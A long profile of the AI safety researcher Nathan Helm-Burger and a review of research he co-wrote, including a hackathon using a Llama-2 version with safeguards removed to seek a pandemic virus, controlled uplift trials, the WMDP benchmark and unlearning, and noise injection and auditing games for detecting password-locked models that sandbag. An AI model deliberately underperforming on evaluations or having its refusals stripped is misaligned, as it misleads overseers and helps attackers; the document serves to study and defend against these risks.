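# Nathan Helm-Burger: career, AI biosecurity research and writing on LessWrong

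## From neuroscience to AI safety

Nathan Helm-Burger is a research manager at MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Helm-Burger studied neuroscience, worked in industry as a data scientist and machine learning engineer, and changed careers in the early 2020s. Since then they have co-written papers on AI and biological risk and posted often on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. On its sister site, the Alignment Forum, a smaller group of members discusses alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

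In their forum writing, Helm-Burger predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, will come soon. They also worry about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

### Neuroscience, industry and a career grant

Helm-Burger's LessWrong profile mentions a master's degree in neuroscience. The Foresight Institute's undated biography, *Nathan Helm-Burger*, adds that Helm-Burger spent five years in industry after graduate school and then four years studying AI alignment and safety. Neither source names the university or the employers, and the subject of any thesis is also unknown.

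The Foresight biography lists the use of neuroscience to improve interpretability, the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained network, among Helm-Burger's research topics. The others are forecasting what AI will be able to do, testing models for biological risk, and corrigibility, which means that an AI system does not resist being corrected or switched off. Helm-Burger has also drawn on old coursework in forum discussions, recalling in one comment a class on imprinting in geese and studies suggesting that a gosling bonds more strongly with a target the more it has had to run after it.

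The best evidence for the change of career is Helm-Burger's own account in *All of Nathan Helm-Burger's Comments + Replies* on the Alignment Forum. Helm-Burger described being three months into a six-month grant to move from general machine learning to AI safety. The grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on risks to humanity's long-run future. Helm-Burger planned to work alone until the last month and then apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and the safety non-profit Redwood Research, but asked whether it would be better to apply at once for a research engineering job on an alignment team. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, first advised waiting, then suggested applying immediately and asking for an interview in three months.

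In another comment from the grant period, Helm-Burger offered to join a scenario exercise as an unpaid full-time volunteer for a couple of weeks, since the grant already covered their living expenses. They later edited the comment to say that they had accepted pay and had taken part only briefly, because they were too distracted by thoughts about how to improve the process.

The grant probably dates from 2021 or 2022. Helm-Burger planned to apply to Anthropic, which did not exist before 2021. His comment page lists the newest comments first, and the grant appears below a reaction to the description of GPT-like models as "simulators", an idea from September 2022. The amount is unknown, which is not very surprising because the fund let its grantees choose whether to appear in public reports. The fund's report on its grants from late 2021, *December 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, mentions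 two recipients who asked to be left out altogether and lists several others without names.

The grants in the same report varied widely. One doctoral student received $20,000 to free up time over nine and a half months to read about AI safety and find mentors, while an anonymous researcher with a strong record in alignment received $90,000 for six months of independent work. These examples don't establish the size of Helm-Burger's grant. The fund has since closed, and EA Funds' *Long-Term Future Fund* page now directs visitors to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

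### SecureBio and LASR Labs

Helm-Burger went to work on AI evaluations at SecureBio, and their public biographies mention no job at any of the four organisations on that list. In a letter to the US standards agency NIST, SecureBio (2024) described itself as a non-profit biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with an affiliated research group at MIT called Sculpting Evolution. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who co-founded SecureBio, heads the group. He is best known for proposing that CRISPR gene editing could spread chosen traits through wild populations.

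These biorisk evaluations test whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of SecureBio's AI team said the team's main goal was to measure frontier models' abilities relevant to biosecurity. In its review of 2025, SecureBio reported several large evaluation projects with leading AI companies. These included assessments of models before release and "expert baselining", in which human experts take the same test as a model for comparison. Helm-Burger's role in this later work is unknown.

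The dates of Helm-Burger's job at SecureBio are also unclear. Papers offer a rough guide. The bibliography page *Nathan Helm-Burger* dates the first, on a hackathon about open-weight models and pandemic risk, to 2023. Two more followed in 2024: WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge built by a large team, and a paper on injecting noise into models to expose hidden abilities. But these dates are weak evidence of when Helm-Burger joined or left SecureBio, and Helm-Burger also worked with people outside it.

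Helm-Burger's choice of biology is easier to understand given their views on open-weight models. On the Alignment Forum they argued that an open-weight model becomes catastrophically dangerous at a much lower level of ability than a closed one, largely because nobody has good ways of controlling it. In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio explained that a user who has the weights can delete the code that imposes safety conditions. The user can also remove some of the model's safety training by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a small dataset. Bengio also saw benefits in openness, since open-weight models speed up safety research (Bengio's own group uses them) and spread power more widely.

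Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to Helm-Burger, mostly agreed but thought the position overlooked that a user needs computing power as well as model weights to do unlimited damage. He argued that if a small number of responsible actors hold most of the world's computing power and keep their own models under control, rogue users and rogue AIs will have trouble setting off a runaway improvement in AI or mounting the largest cyberattacks, which gives everyone else more time. But he made an important exception: limits on computing power do not help much if a model can easily guide someone to a catastrophic bioweapon without much computation or skilled labour. That seems right, and it makes biology the area where Helm-Burger's worry about open-weight models is hardest to answer, though whether any model has reached that level is a separate, empirical question.

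In 2025 Helm-Burger joined LASR Labs, a London programme where small teams work on supervised AI safety projects. Mary Phuong supervised his five-person team. The team's paper, *CoT Red-Handed* (Arnav, Bernabeu-Pérez and colleagues, 2025), found that monitoring a model's written reasoning helps to catch subtle sabotage but can be surprisingly bad at catching blatant harm. The project took him from biology into AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to evade oversight.

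### Research manager at MATS

Helm-Burger's LessWrong profile is out of date and still lists SecureBio as their employer. As of November 2026, the MATS team page lists a research manager called Nathan, without a surname, who has a background in neuroscience, data science and machine learning engineering. His entry lists past research on AI control, the detection of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model on a test of its abilities), and biorisk evaluations such as WMDP. Each area matches a paper that Helm-Burger co-wrote, and Helm-Burger mentions working at MATS in a LessWrong comment, so this is almost certainly the same person. Neither the team page nor the comment gives a start date for the job.

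MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, runs a ten-week research fellowship and has offices in Berkeley and London. It pairs each fellow with a mentor, usually an established academic, industry or independent researcher. Applicants choose among tracks including empirical work, theory, policy, systems security and biosecurity. They don't need experience in AI safety, but they must show technical aptitude, research potential or relevant operational experience. The autumn 2026 round ran from 28 September to 4 December, and some fellows continue into an extension phase.

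Mentors bring expertise in the subject and guide the project, while research managers work alongside them to help the fellow get it done. Depending on the person, that can mean sharpening a research question, designing a study, giving technical advice or coaching a fellow on what to do after the programme. MATS employs more than two dozen research managers, including a former US diplomat, an actuary and a man who spent seven years analysing data for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. Compared with some of these colleagues, Helm-Burger is a fairly conventional hire, having published in the field and been through a similar programme at LASR Labs. Their own publications will now be a less complete measure of their influence, because a good research manager's results appear mostly in other people's papers.

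### Whether safety researchers should quit AI companies

In the comment that mentions MATS, Helm-Burger thinks many people who care about safety should stay at the companies building the most advanced AI. In Helm-Burger's view, a lot of safety research is "net neutral or slightly net negative", but a small fraction is hugely valuable and critical to whether humanity survives the next ten years. Many of the most promising lines of work need enormous computing power, and AI companies are a major source of it. Helm-Burger considers access to that computing power far more important than any plausible benefit from quitting, but acknowledges that a job at MATS may bias their view.

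Helm-Burger estimates that the experiments that excite them most would cost tens of millions of dollars per attempt on rented hardware and would probably take many attempts. They ask whether anyone has $100 million of computing power for each of 100 research teams, a total of $10 billion. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Helm-Burger's entry into the field, gave out about $2.1 million in its entire late-2021 round, a small fraction of the cost of one such attempt.

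The date of the comment and the discussion it belonged to are unknown, but the question became very public in the autumn of 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning about the risks that AI companies were taking. People had left AI companies with such warnings before, but according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, it was new for key staff who remained at Anthropic to publicly endorse the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio (2026) made the most direct appeal a month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

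Bengio's essay grants Helm-Burger's main premise that people inside the companies have vastly more information and resources than the public. But Bengio thinks their safety work is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio also played down colleagues' warnings for years through motivated reasoning, believing whatever made it possible to carry on with work they loved. The belief that "I can do more good from the inside" deserves suspicion for the same reason, although it may still be true.

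Bengio offers an alternative in LawZero, the non-profit they founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. That is a lot of money for academic research, but Helm-Burger estimates that it would buy enough computing power for only two research teams. Bengio writes of a plan to secure billions more. If that money arrives, the case for staying at the companies will be much weaker, because it depends on them having something that safety researchers can't get elsewhere.

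Even now, Helm-Burger's argument covers fewer people than it may seem to. If most safety research does no good, most safety researchers at AI companies are not doing the critical work, and access to computing power gives them no reason to stay unless they can switch to that work. For the few who are already doing it, the argument holds only if the companies are willing to spend tens of millions of dollars on a safety experiment. Bengio, who says that the companies have made safety research a lower priority, would doubt that they are. So would Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition drives every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind is too damaging.

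Helm-Burger's estimate is also one-sided, because it prices the computing power that a researcher would give up by leaving but puts no figure on what leaving might achieve. Benton's next employer is METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. The value of such a move depends on what outside scrutiny can get the companies to change, and the cost of renting hardware is a poor guide to that.

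## The 2023 hackathon on open-weight models and pandemic risk

In 2023 Meta released the weights of Llama-2, a family of language models. Within two days people had published versions without the safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Helm-Burger and eight co-authors, mostly from SecureBio and MIT, asked what would happen when open-weight models knew much more about biology in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access...?* (Gopal et al., 2023). They ran a hackathon in which volunteers posed as bioterrorists, and concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents, however good the original safeguards were.

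Three years later, the paper looks right about how easily safeguards can be removed. Its claim about pandemics is plausible but unproven, and the hackathon could not test it.

### A stand-in for a future model

Helm-Burger and his coauthors used Llama-2 to stand in for a hypothetical future model that would be far more capable and have safeguards that never failed. Llama-2 sometimes answered a dangerous question if the user made it look innocent. But it nearly always refused users who openly announced a plan to kill people, as a perfectly safeguarded model would refuse every dangerous question, disguised or not. Participants were therefore told to make their pretended intentions as obvious as possible. Under that rule, the ordinary Llama-2 behaved roughly like the hypothetical model, and the extra help from a version without safeguards showed what releasing the weights would make available.

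This is a neat way to isolate the effect of safeguards, but it does not measure the difference in capability. The paper extrapolated that difference, assuming that later models would give more complete, accurate and accessible answers.

The 17 participants came from the Boston area and ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, though none of the students specialised in viruses. They had one to three hours to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose it because it has a terrible history but probably couldn't cause a severe pandemic now, since people have immunity from exposure to its modern descendants. Participants put their questions to a "Base" version of Llama-2-70B, the largest model in the family, which had its safeguards, and a "Spicy" version without them. They could also search the web for papers.

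Eleven of the 17 participants strictly followed the rule about open malice. Base almost always refused them, while Spicy nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics or the law. The researchers scored the conversations against a private checklist of the information a person would need. Nobody obtained all of it, but one participant came very close. All but one found Spicy much more helpful than Base, though its invented references and factual mistakes wasted a lot of their time.

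Where participants had missed something, the authors questioned Spicy themselves and found that it could supply the information. They also worked through a complete plan in less than an hour. These tests show what information the model contained, but they are weak evidence of what a novice could get from it, because the authors already knew which questions to ask and which answers to ignore.

Outside developers had made the unrestricted version of Llama-2-70B for about $200. The paper estimated that renting the hardware to train the original model would cost about $3 million to $6 million, at least 15,000 times as much. Almost anyone can therefore afford to remove the safeguards from a model that few organisations could afford to train, and the developer can't recall released copies.

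According to the contributions note, Helm-Burger conceived the study with Esvelt, Gopal and Justen, did the tuning, and kept the models running during the feasibility tests and the hackathon "on short notice with little backup". Other people organised the experiments, led the event and processed the conversations. Esvelt wrote the checklist and the first draft, and all the authors edited and approved the paper. The tuning was presumably an extra round of training on published virology papers, since the outside developers had already removed the safeguards. The extra training cost about $20, and the authors reported that it made no appreciable difference to what the model could do.

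### The missing control group

The hackathon compared a model that refuses with one that doesn't, but it had no similar group of volunteers using only the web. It therefore couldn't measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with other sources, such as web search.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer 1a3orn made this objection in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), a long attack on the evidence about open models and bioterrorism. In 1a3orn's view, anyone who wants to restrict open-weight models on these grounds must show both that the models provide information people can't easily get elsewhere and that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. With atomic bombs, for instance, the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

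By this standard the hackathon shows very little. The authors drew up their checklist from public sources, so experts could find the information without a model, and nobody checked how much of it a novice could find without one. 1a3orn also blamed the funder, Open Philanthropy, for paying for research that would give the same result whatever the truth was. The criticism of the design is fair, because without a control group no result could have shown that the unlocked model was harmless.

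Critics of the paper's first version had objected that a model tuned on virology papers would naturally repeat what was in them, so the papers rather than the model were the source of the danger. The second version, posted on 1 November 2023, added that this tuning had made no real difference. 1a3orn also pointed out that the paper gave no experiment to support this claim.

In response to the point that the information was already public, the paper argued that a model explains difficult material to non-experts, saves them from searching through many pages, and helps them judge quickly whether an idea would work. It added that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. It did not claim that models reveal secrets. 1a3orn answered with a parody set in a world where web search arrived only in 2020. Biosecurity researchers there could use almost the same paragraph to argue that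 Google search is too dangerous.

The parody shows that ease of access can't justify a restriction by itself. But it doesn't show that models are no more dangerous than search engines, because a model that answers follow-up questions might help a novice far more than a page of links. An experiment could measure the difference, but the hackathon had no comparison group using only search engines.

One of the authors, speaking personally, conceded much of this on LessWrong. The team had considered a search-only group beforehand but decided against it, and the author agreed that the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But he stood by the claim about future models and asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have almost no effect on ordinary biological research in the next three to ten years. Anyone who would refuse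 that bet needs a reason to think that weapons research is different. This is a good challenge, but it supports a general expectation of risk and gives little indication of how large that risk is.

Jeff Kaufman, who worked with several of the authors at SecureBio, thought they had conflated two claims. In *Public Weights?* (2023), he wrote that they had shown pretty well that publishing a model's weights lets other people remove its safeguards. He saw it as a separate question whether unlocked models were already helpful to a would-be attacker, and he wanted a follow-up with a control group. He guessed that people without a model would do quite a bit worse, but the probability of that on a prediction market was only 17%.

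### Liability and insurance for released weights

Gopal and colleagues wanted developers who release model weights to be liable for resulting catastrophes regardless of fault, much as the owners of nuclear power plants are for damage their plants cause. They expected that under the EU's draft AI Act, liability for a pandemic would probably fall on the unknown person who unlocked a model rather than the company that released it. They didn't propose an outright ban on open-weight models.

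Under their rule, lawmakers would first define a catastrophe by its death toll or economic damage, perhaps as a fraction of Covid-19's. A developer would then be liable if its released model contributed, even indirectly, to any foreseeable catastrophe above that threshold, no matter who misused the model. The rule would also apply if an employee leaked the weights or an outsider stole them, but not if the weights stayed under the company's control.

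Developers would have to insure themselves against this liability or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would charge more for models with dangerous biological abilities, less for models that outside evaluators had tested thoroughly, and nothing extra for models with no feasible path to a catastrophe. This would give developers a reason to pay for good tests, and the government would not have to specify them.

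One critic on LessWrong thought this would amount to a ban, and that if the government had demanded catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, there would be no open-source industry today. The objection has some merit, because a developer that gives its weights away receives only a small part of the benefit they create, so even a fairly priced premium could prevent releases that do more good than harm. Insurers would also find it hard to calculate a fair price, since there are no past AI-assisted pandemics to base it on.

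The proposal allows lawmakers to cap the liability, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators in the United States. A cap would make the insurance easier to sell, but it would leave taxpayers with the largest losses, which the proposal is meant to shift onto developers.

### Controlled trials of uplift

In 2024 OpenAI and the research institute RAND both published studies that made the missing comparison, between people planning biological attacks with and without a language model. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from using the model. But models have improved greatly since then, and two studies from February 2026 are more informative.

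SecureBio took part in one of them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models and the others had only the web. Accuracy was about 5% with only the web and just over 17% with models, a large effect of about three and a half times. The headline figure, that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the web on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

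An exception in the same study fits 1a3orn's argument about substitutes. When the researchers gave every participant the key published paper for one long virology task, access to models made no significant difference. The result is less reliable because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests. Still, it suggests that much of the help novices get from models may be in finding the right source.

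Performance on a computer is also a poor guide to performance in a laboratory. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) noted, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such advice into practical results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, 153 novices, randomly assigned to work with or without language models, attempted laboratory tasks that model the process of building a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the web (6.6%).

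The models seemed to help a little. People who used them got further on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A pooled analysis estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial was less sensitive than planned because so few people in either group succeeded. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference. It is therefore much stronger evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one.

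These results are consistent if information isn't the main obstacle for novices. A model helps them answer hard questions, but they still lack the practical skill to do the work. This weakens the hackathon paper's inference from information to access, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. Trained biologists may be a greater concern because they already have the practical skills. In 2026 Anthropic reported that experts planning for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 with its models and 0.37 with the web alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. No laboratory trial with experts appears to have been published.

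Both of the February 2026 studies used closed models, but they are still relevant to open ones. Hong and colleagues ran theirs without the usual safety classifiers, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the novices with access to models reported no difficulty getting past safeguards. The Zhang result also weakens the contrast between open and closed models that the hackathon depended on. If the safeguards on closed models barely slow people down, releasing the weights adds less risk than it would if those safeguards were perfect. A company can still repair a closed model or block a user, but it can't do either once people have downloaded the weights.

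### How far open models have come

The hackathon paper correctly predicted that open models would become much more capable. In August 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) warns that open models could soon cross critical danger thresholds, since the developers of closed models report that their own systems are approaching those thresholds.

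Gopal and colleagues' approach of fine-tuning an open model for misuse to assess its risks has become fairly mainstream. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that attackers would modify it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. This training was far more intensive than the hackathon team's, which consisted of $20 of extra training on virology papers. The resulting model did worse than o3, which was below the level of biological risk that OpenAI classes as "High". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats malicious fine-tuning as part of any worst-case assessment of an open model.

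OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also supports the release by arguing that on most biology tests, some other open model already scored about as well. This resembles 1a3orn's reasoning, except that the substitute is another model instead of a search engine. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available, but criticizes most evaluations for still not making this comparison systematically.

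If developers rely on this argument for every release, and each model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully say it added little risk even as the total risk becomes large.

### Safeguards that survive a release

Gopal and colleagues claimed that releasing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would be dangerous no matter how robust its safeguards were. This still seems right for ordinary safeguards, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. But a developer could try to produce a model that never learned the dangerous material, so that removing its safeguards would reveal much less.

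O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing documents about sensitive biology from the training data and training several models from scratch. Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' unrelated abilities, and it took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Attackers can usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about biological threats.

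These models had 6.9 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as the one in the hackathon, so the result may not carry over to the largest models. A bigger problem is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Gopal and colleagues worried mainly that a model could act as a tutor and help people understand public material. Filtering would remove only part of that worry if the model could still explain the papers when given them.

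Even so, filtering is the most promising answer so far to the claim that no safeguard can survive a release. O'Brien and colleagues found that it worked better when combined with another defence, but nothing they tested withstood attackers who both retrained a model and gave it outside information.

### A lower threshold for catastrophe

Helm-Burger's claim that open-weight models have a lower threshold for catastrophe is based on the same reasoning. A closed model can contribute to a catastrophe only if it is capable of helping and its owner's controls fail. With an open model, the capability may be enough, because anyone can remove the controls.

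In the reply about limited computing power, Greenblatt also suggested a more general way to think about the threshold. Greenblatt assumes that once a very powerful model is open, nobody can rule out a small or moderate number of extremely harmful acts, by its users or by the AI itself. The threshold then depends on how much damage a few such acts can do, and a pathogen that spreads from person to person may need only one release.

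Greenblatt therefore mentions restricting access to laboratories as a possible defence, which is close to 1a3orn's point about uranium. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to think this would help. About 94% of their novices failed to complete the core tasks even though they were given a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, both of which an attacker would first have to obtain.

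Helm-Burger's claim is convincing as a comparison between two equally capable models, at least in biology. It doesn't establish how capable a model has to be before its release becomes catastrophic. The mid-2025 models in the laboratory trial were probably below that level for novices, but open models have had more than a year to improve since then. A trial with current models would be much better evidence than another extrapolation.

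## Tests for dangerous knowledge and hidden ability

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial took eight weeks, so developers can hardly repeat it for every new model. Helm-Burger co-wrote two papers about quicker tests, both first posted in 2024. One presents a public exam on subjects closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The other is about detecting models that deliberately do badly on such exams.

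Neither paper was mainly Helm-Burger's project. Helm-Burger is listed twelfth among more than fifty authors on the exam paper and third among ten on the other. Their exact share of the work is unknown, but the exam paper gives their affiliation as SecureBio, which suggests that they helped with the biology part of the exam.

### WMDP's proxy questions

AI companies kept their early tests of dangerous knowledge private, so outside researchers could not use them to develop remedies. Publishing questions about how to build weapons would have helped those researchers, but the danger of spreading that knowledge outweighed the benefit. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses questions about knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 4,157 multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 about biology, 2,225 about cybersecurity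 and 412 about chemistry. It cost more than $200,000 to develop. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) gives the size of the public dataset as 3,668 questions, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

Some questions cover a precursor of the dangerous knowledge. Designing a new virus, for example, would first require understanding published research on enhancing existing ones, so a model that knows nothing about that research is unlikely to be much help. Other questions cover a single component. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and a question can cover one of these without describing a working weapon. In chemistry, a topic such as synthesis ranges from harmless to highly sensitive, and the questions are near the boundary between the two.

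Experts used their own view of the risks to flag questions that looked sensitive, and the team dropped all of them. Two other experts then checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Finally, outside lawyers helped the team check the dataset against US export controls.

During the screening, the team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them as a private test. Two open models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the sensitive ones. But Li and colleagues go too far when they describe this as evidence that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, because the private questions test knowledge in the same multiple-choice format and nobody in the study tried to use the answers.

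### Unlearning dangerous knowledge

The second purpose of WMDP is to measure unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge. A user who tricks a model past its safeguards can get dangerous information from it, unless unlearning has successfully removed that information.

Li and colleagues developed a method called CUT, which later papers also call RMU. It works on a model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it reads. The researchers give the original model two prompts, one describing it as a novice in some dangerous subject and one describing it as an expert. Subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones gives a direction, *h*, that roughly represents not knowing the subject. They then fine-tune the model to minimise a sum of two penalties:

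total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

The forget loss, applied to dangerous text, is the squared distance between the new model's activations and a target. The target is the original model's activations plus *c* × *h*, where *c* sets how hard to push towards the novice. The retain loss, applied to harmless text from Wikipedia, is the squared distance between the new activations and the original ones. The weight α sets how strongly training favours preserving everything else. It needs tuning for each model, and the researchers used 5,000 for one and 7 for the other.

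They tried this on biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they doubted the benefit would justify the damage to general ability. The table gives the scores, including MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects that measures general knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
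| Zephyr-7B, after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B, after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

This was a large improvement on three earlier methods, which all left Zephyr's biology score at 43% or higher and reduced its general knowledge more. But the models lost much more knowledge of some neighbouring subjects than their overall MMLU scores suggest. Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, and Yi's score on computer security fell from 84% to 46%, which are large enough drops for a medical student or a network administrator to notice. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. This would help if the company can tell who deserves approval.

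### Whether unlearning lasts

Early results were promising. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers from the unlearned models' activations, but the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated attack that searches for nonsense strings to bypass a model's refusals. It succeeded against the original Yi model in fewer than 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. The evidence from the attack is thin because it used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

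When the researchers fine-tuned an unlearned model on a cybersecurity corpus, however, its WMDP score recovered. Later research, including O'Brien and colleagues' work on filtering, has generally suggested that a modest amount of further training can restore much of what a model seemed to have lost.

Unlearning is mainly useful for closed models, because the company hosting one can reapply CUT after a customer fine-tunes it. The method offers little protection in the situation that worried Helm-Burger and their co-authors in the hackathon paper.

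Researchers still use WMDP to compare unlearning methods. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reported a method that lowered WMDP scores further than CUT did and kept slightly more general knowledge. Its experiments used Zephyr-7B again and a smaller model, Phi-1.5B. WMDP is probably not much use for telling today's strongest models apart, at least in biology. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 81.6% on the biology questions, which left the much better models that followed little room to improve, and 51.8% on the cybersecurity questions, which left more.

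### Adding noise to catch a sandbagger

Tests of this kind are accurate only if the model answers as well as it can. A sandbagging model could deliberately get a low WMDP score even though it could answer most of the questions correctly. A developer might train it to do this to mislead a regulator, or the behaviour might emerge unintentionally.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) proposed a simple check in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. An evaluator records a model's score on a test, adds small random numbers to the model's weights, and runs the test again. The evaluator repeats this with larger numbers and with fresh random draws, then looks at how the score changes.

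Training has tuned an honest model's weights to give good answers, so random changes should mostly lower its accuracy, until with enough noise it is only guessing. A sandbagging model uses its weights both to work out the right answer and to withhold it, and noise can damage either ability. If noise disrupts the withholding first, the score rises, then falls when heavier noise also destroys the underlying ability. The withholding won't always fail first, so the method should catch a sandbagger only some of the time. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true...*, a small replication on LessWrong, used a prompt telling a small Qwen model to do badly on school mathematics problems. Noise revealed the model's real ability for some random draws but not for others.

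Tice and colleagues measured the effect with an improvement ratio, the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later saw ratios that were typically about 2 when a prompt told the model to sandbag. At that ratio, a model that scores 30% on an exam would reach 60% with the right amount of noise. An honest model should have a ratio close to 1, so sandbagging would be easy to spot if the gap were always this wide.

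### The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game

The institute's researchers set a harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and a blue team had to work out which ones. The red team had "password-locked" the sandbaggers, training them to underperform unless a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. One, Cedar, closely imitated a weaker model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking tasks. The red team gave the three benign models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

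After 160 hours of work, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly, and its report described one of the sandbaggers as "the only model that should be deployed". When it was allowed to fine-tune the models, it got two right.

The researchers tried noise injection only after the game, when they already knew the answers. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed normally. A model that starts at 30% would rise to 32.8% with the first ratio and 31.1% with the second. The gap was statistically significant across all the tasks, but the results varied by more than the gap, so an evaluator with one suspicious model would learn very little. Taylor and Bloom added in the LessWrong post *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the method took a surprising amount of computation.

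Taylor and colleagues did not repeat the original experiment exactly. They added a restricted, "low-rank" kind of noise through small add-on modules, and a different kind might have worked better. Still, the fall from about 2 to 1.094 is hard to dismiss. One plausible explanation is that a model instructed to fail has to keep following that instruction while it answers, which noise can easily disrupt, whereas Cedar had been trained to give weak answers by default. Taylor and Bloom suspect that their sandbaggers did not represent themselves as sandbagging, and they are unsure whether a model that schemed on its own would be easier or harder to catch.

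It is also unclear how common sandbagging is outside experiments. In an earlier update, UK AISI reviewed data from its past tests of many models and found no overt signs of sandbagging, though some models had shown awareness that they were being evaluated. This is only mildly reassuring, because Cedar also left no overt signs.

### Honest models that improve with noise

A deeper difficulty is that noise often helped Taylor and colleagues' benign models, which had no hidden ability. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that this is quite normal. They made 1,000 random changes to the weights of each of several Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often a change improved the model's score. Improvements were rare in small models and became steadily more common as the models got larger. Some of the improvements came merely from better formatting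 of the answers.

This undermines the assumption that noise should hardly ever help an honest model, and the problem is greatest for the large models that evaluators care about. The improvement ratio makes the problem worse because it takes the best result from many attempts, and each additional attempt makes it more likely that an honest model will improve by chance at least once.

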